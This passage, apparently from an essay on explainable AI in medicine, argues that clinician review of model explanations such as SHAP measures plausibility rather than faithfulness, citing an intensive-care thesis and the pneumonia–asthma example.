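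Many researchers also ask experts whether an explanation looks right. In the intensive-care thesis, a panel of clinicians reviewed each model's most important inputs, and those of the more accurate models were more clinically relevant. This suggests that accurate models learned real medical patterns, but it does not show that SHAP described those models correctly. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), clinicians ranked four explanation methods by how understandable and reasonable they seemed. The researchers had first made sure the examples contained nothing obviously incorrect or irrelevant, so the clinicians had little chance to reject a method for producing such output.

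Expert approval measures plausibility, so experts may reject a faithful explanation. If the pneumonia networks had learned to associate asthma with low risk, a faithful explanation would have shown this, and a panel of doctors would probably have marked the association as a mistake.
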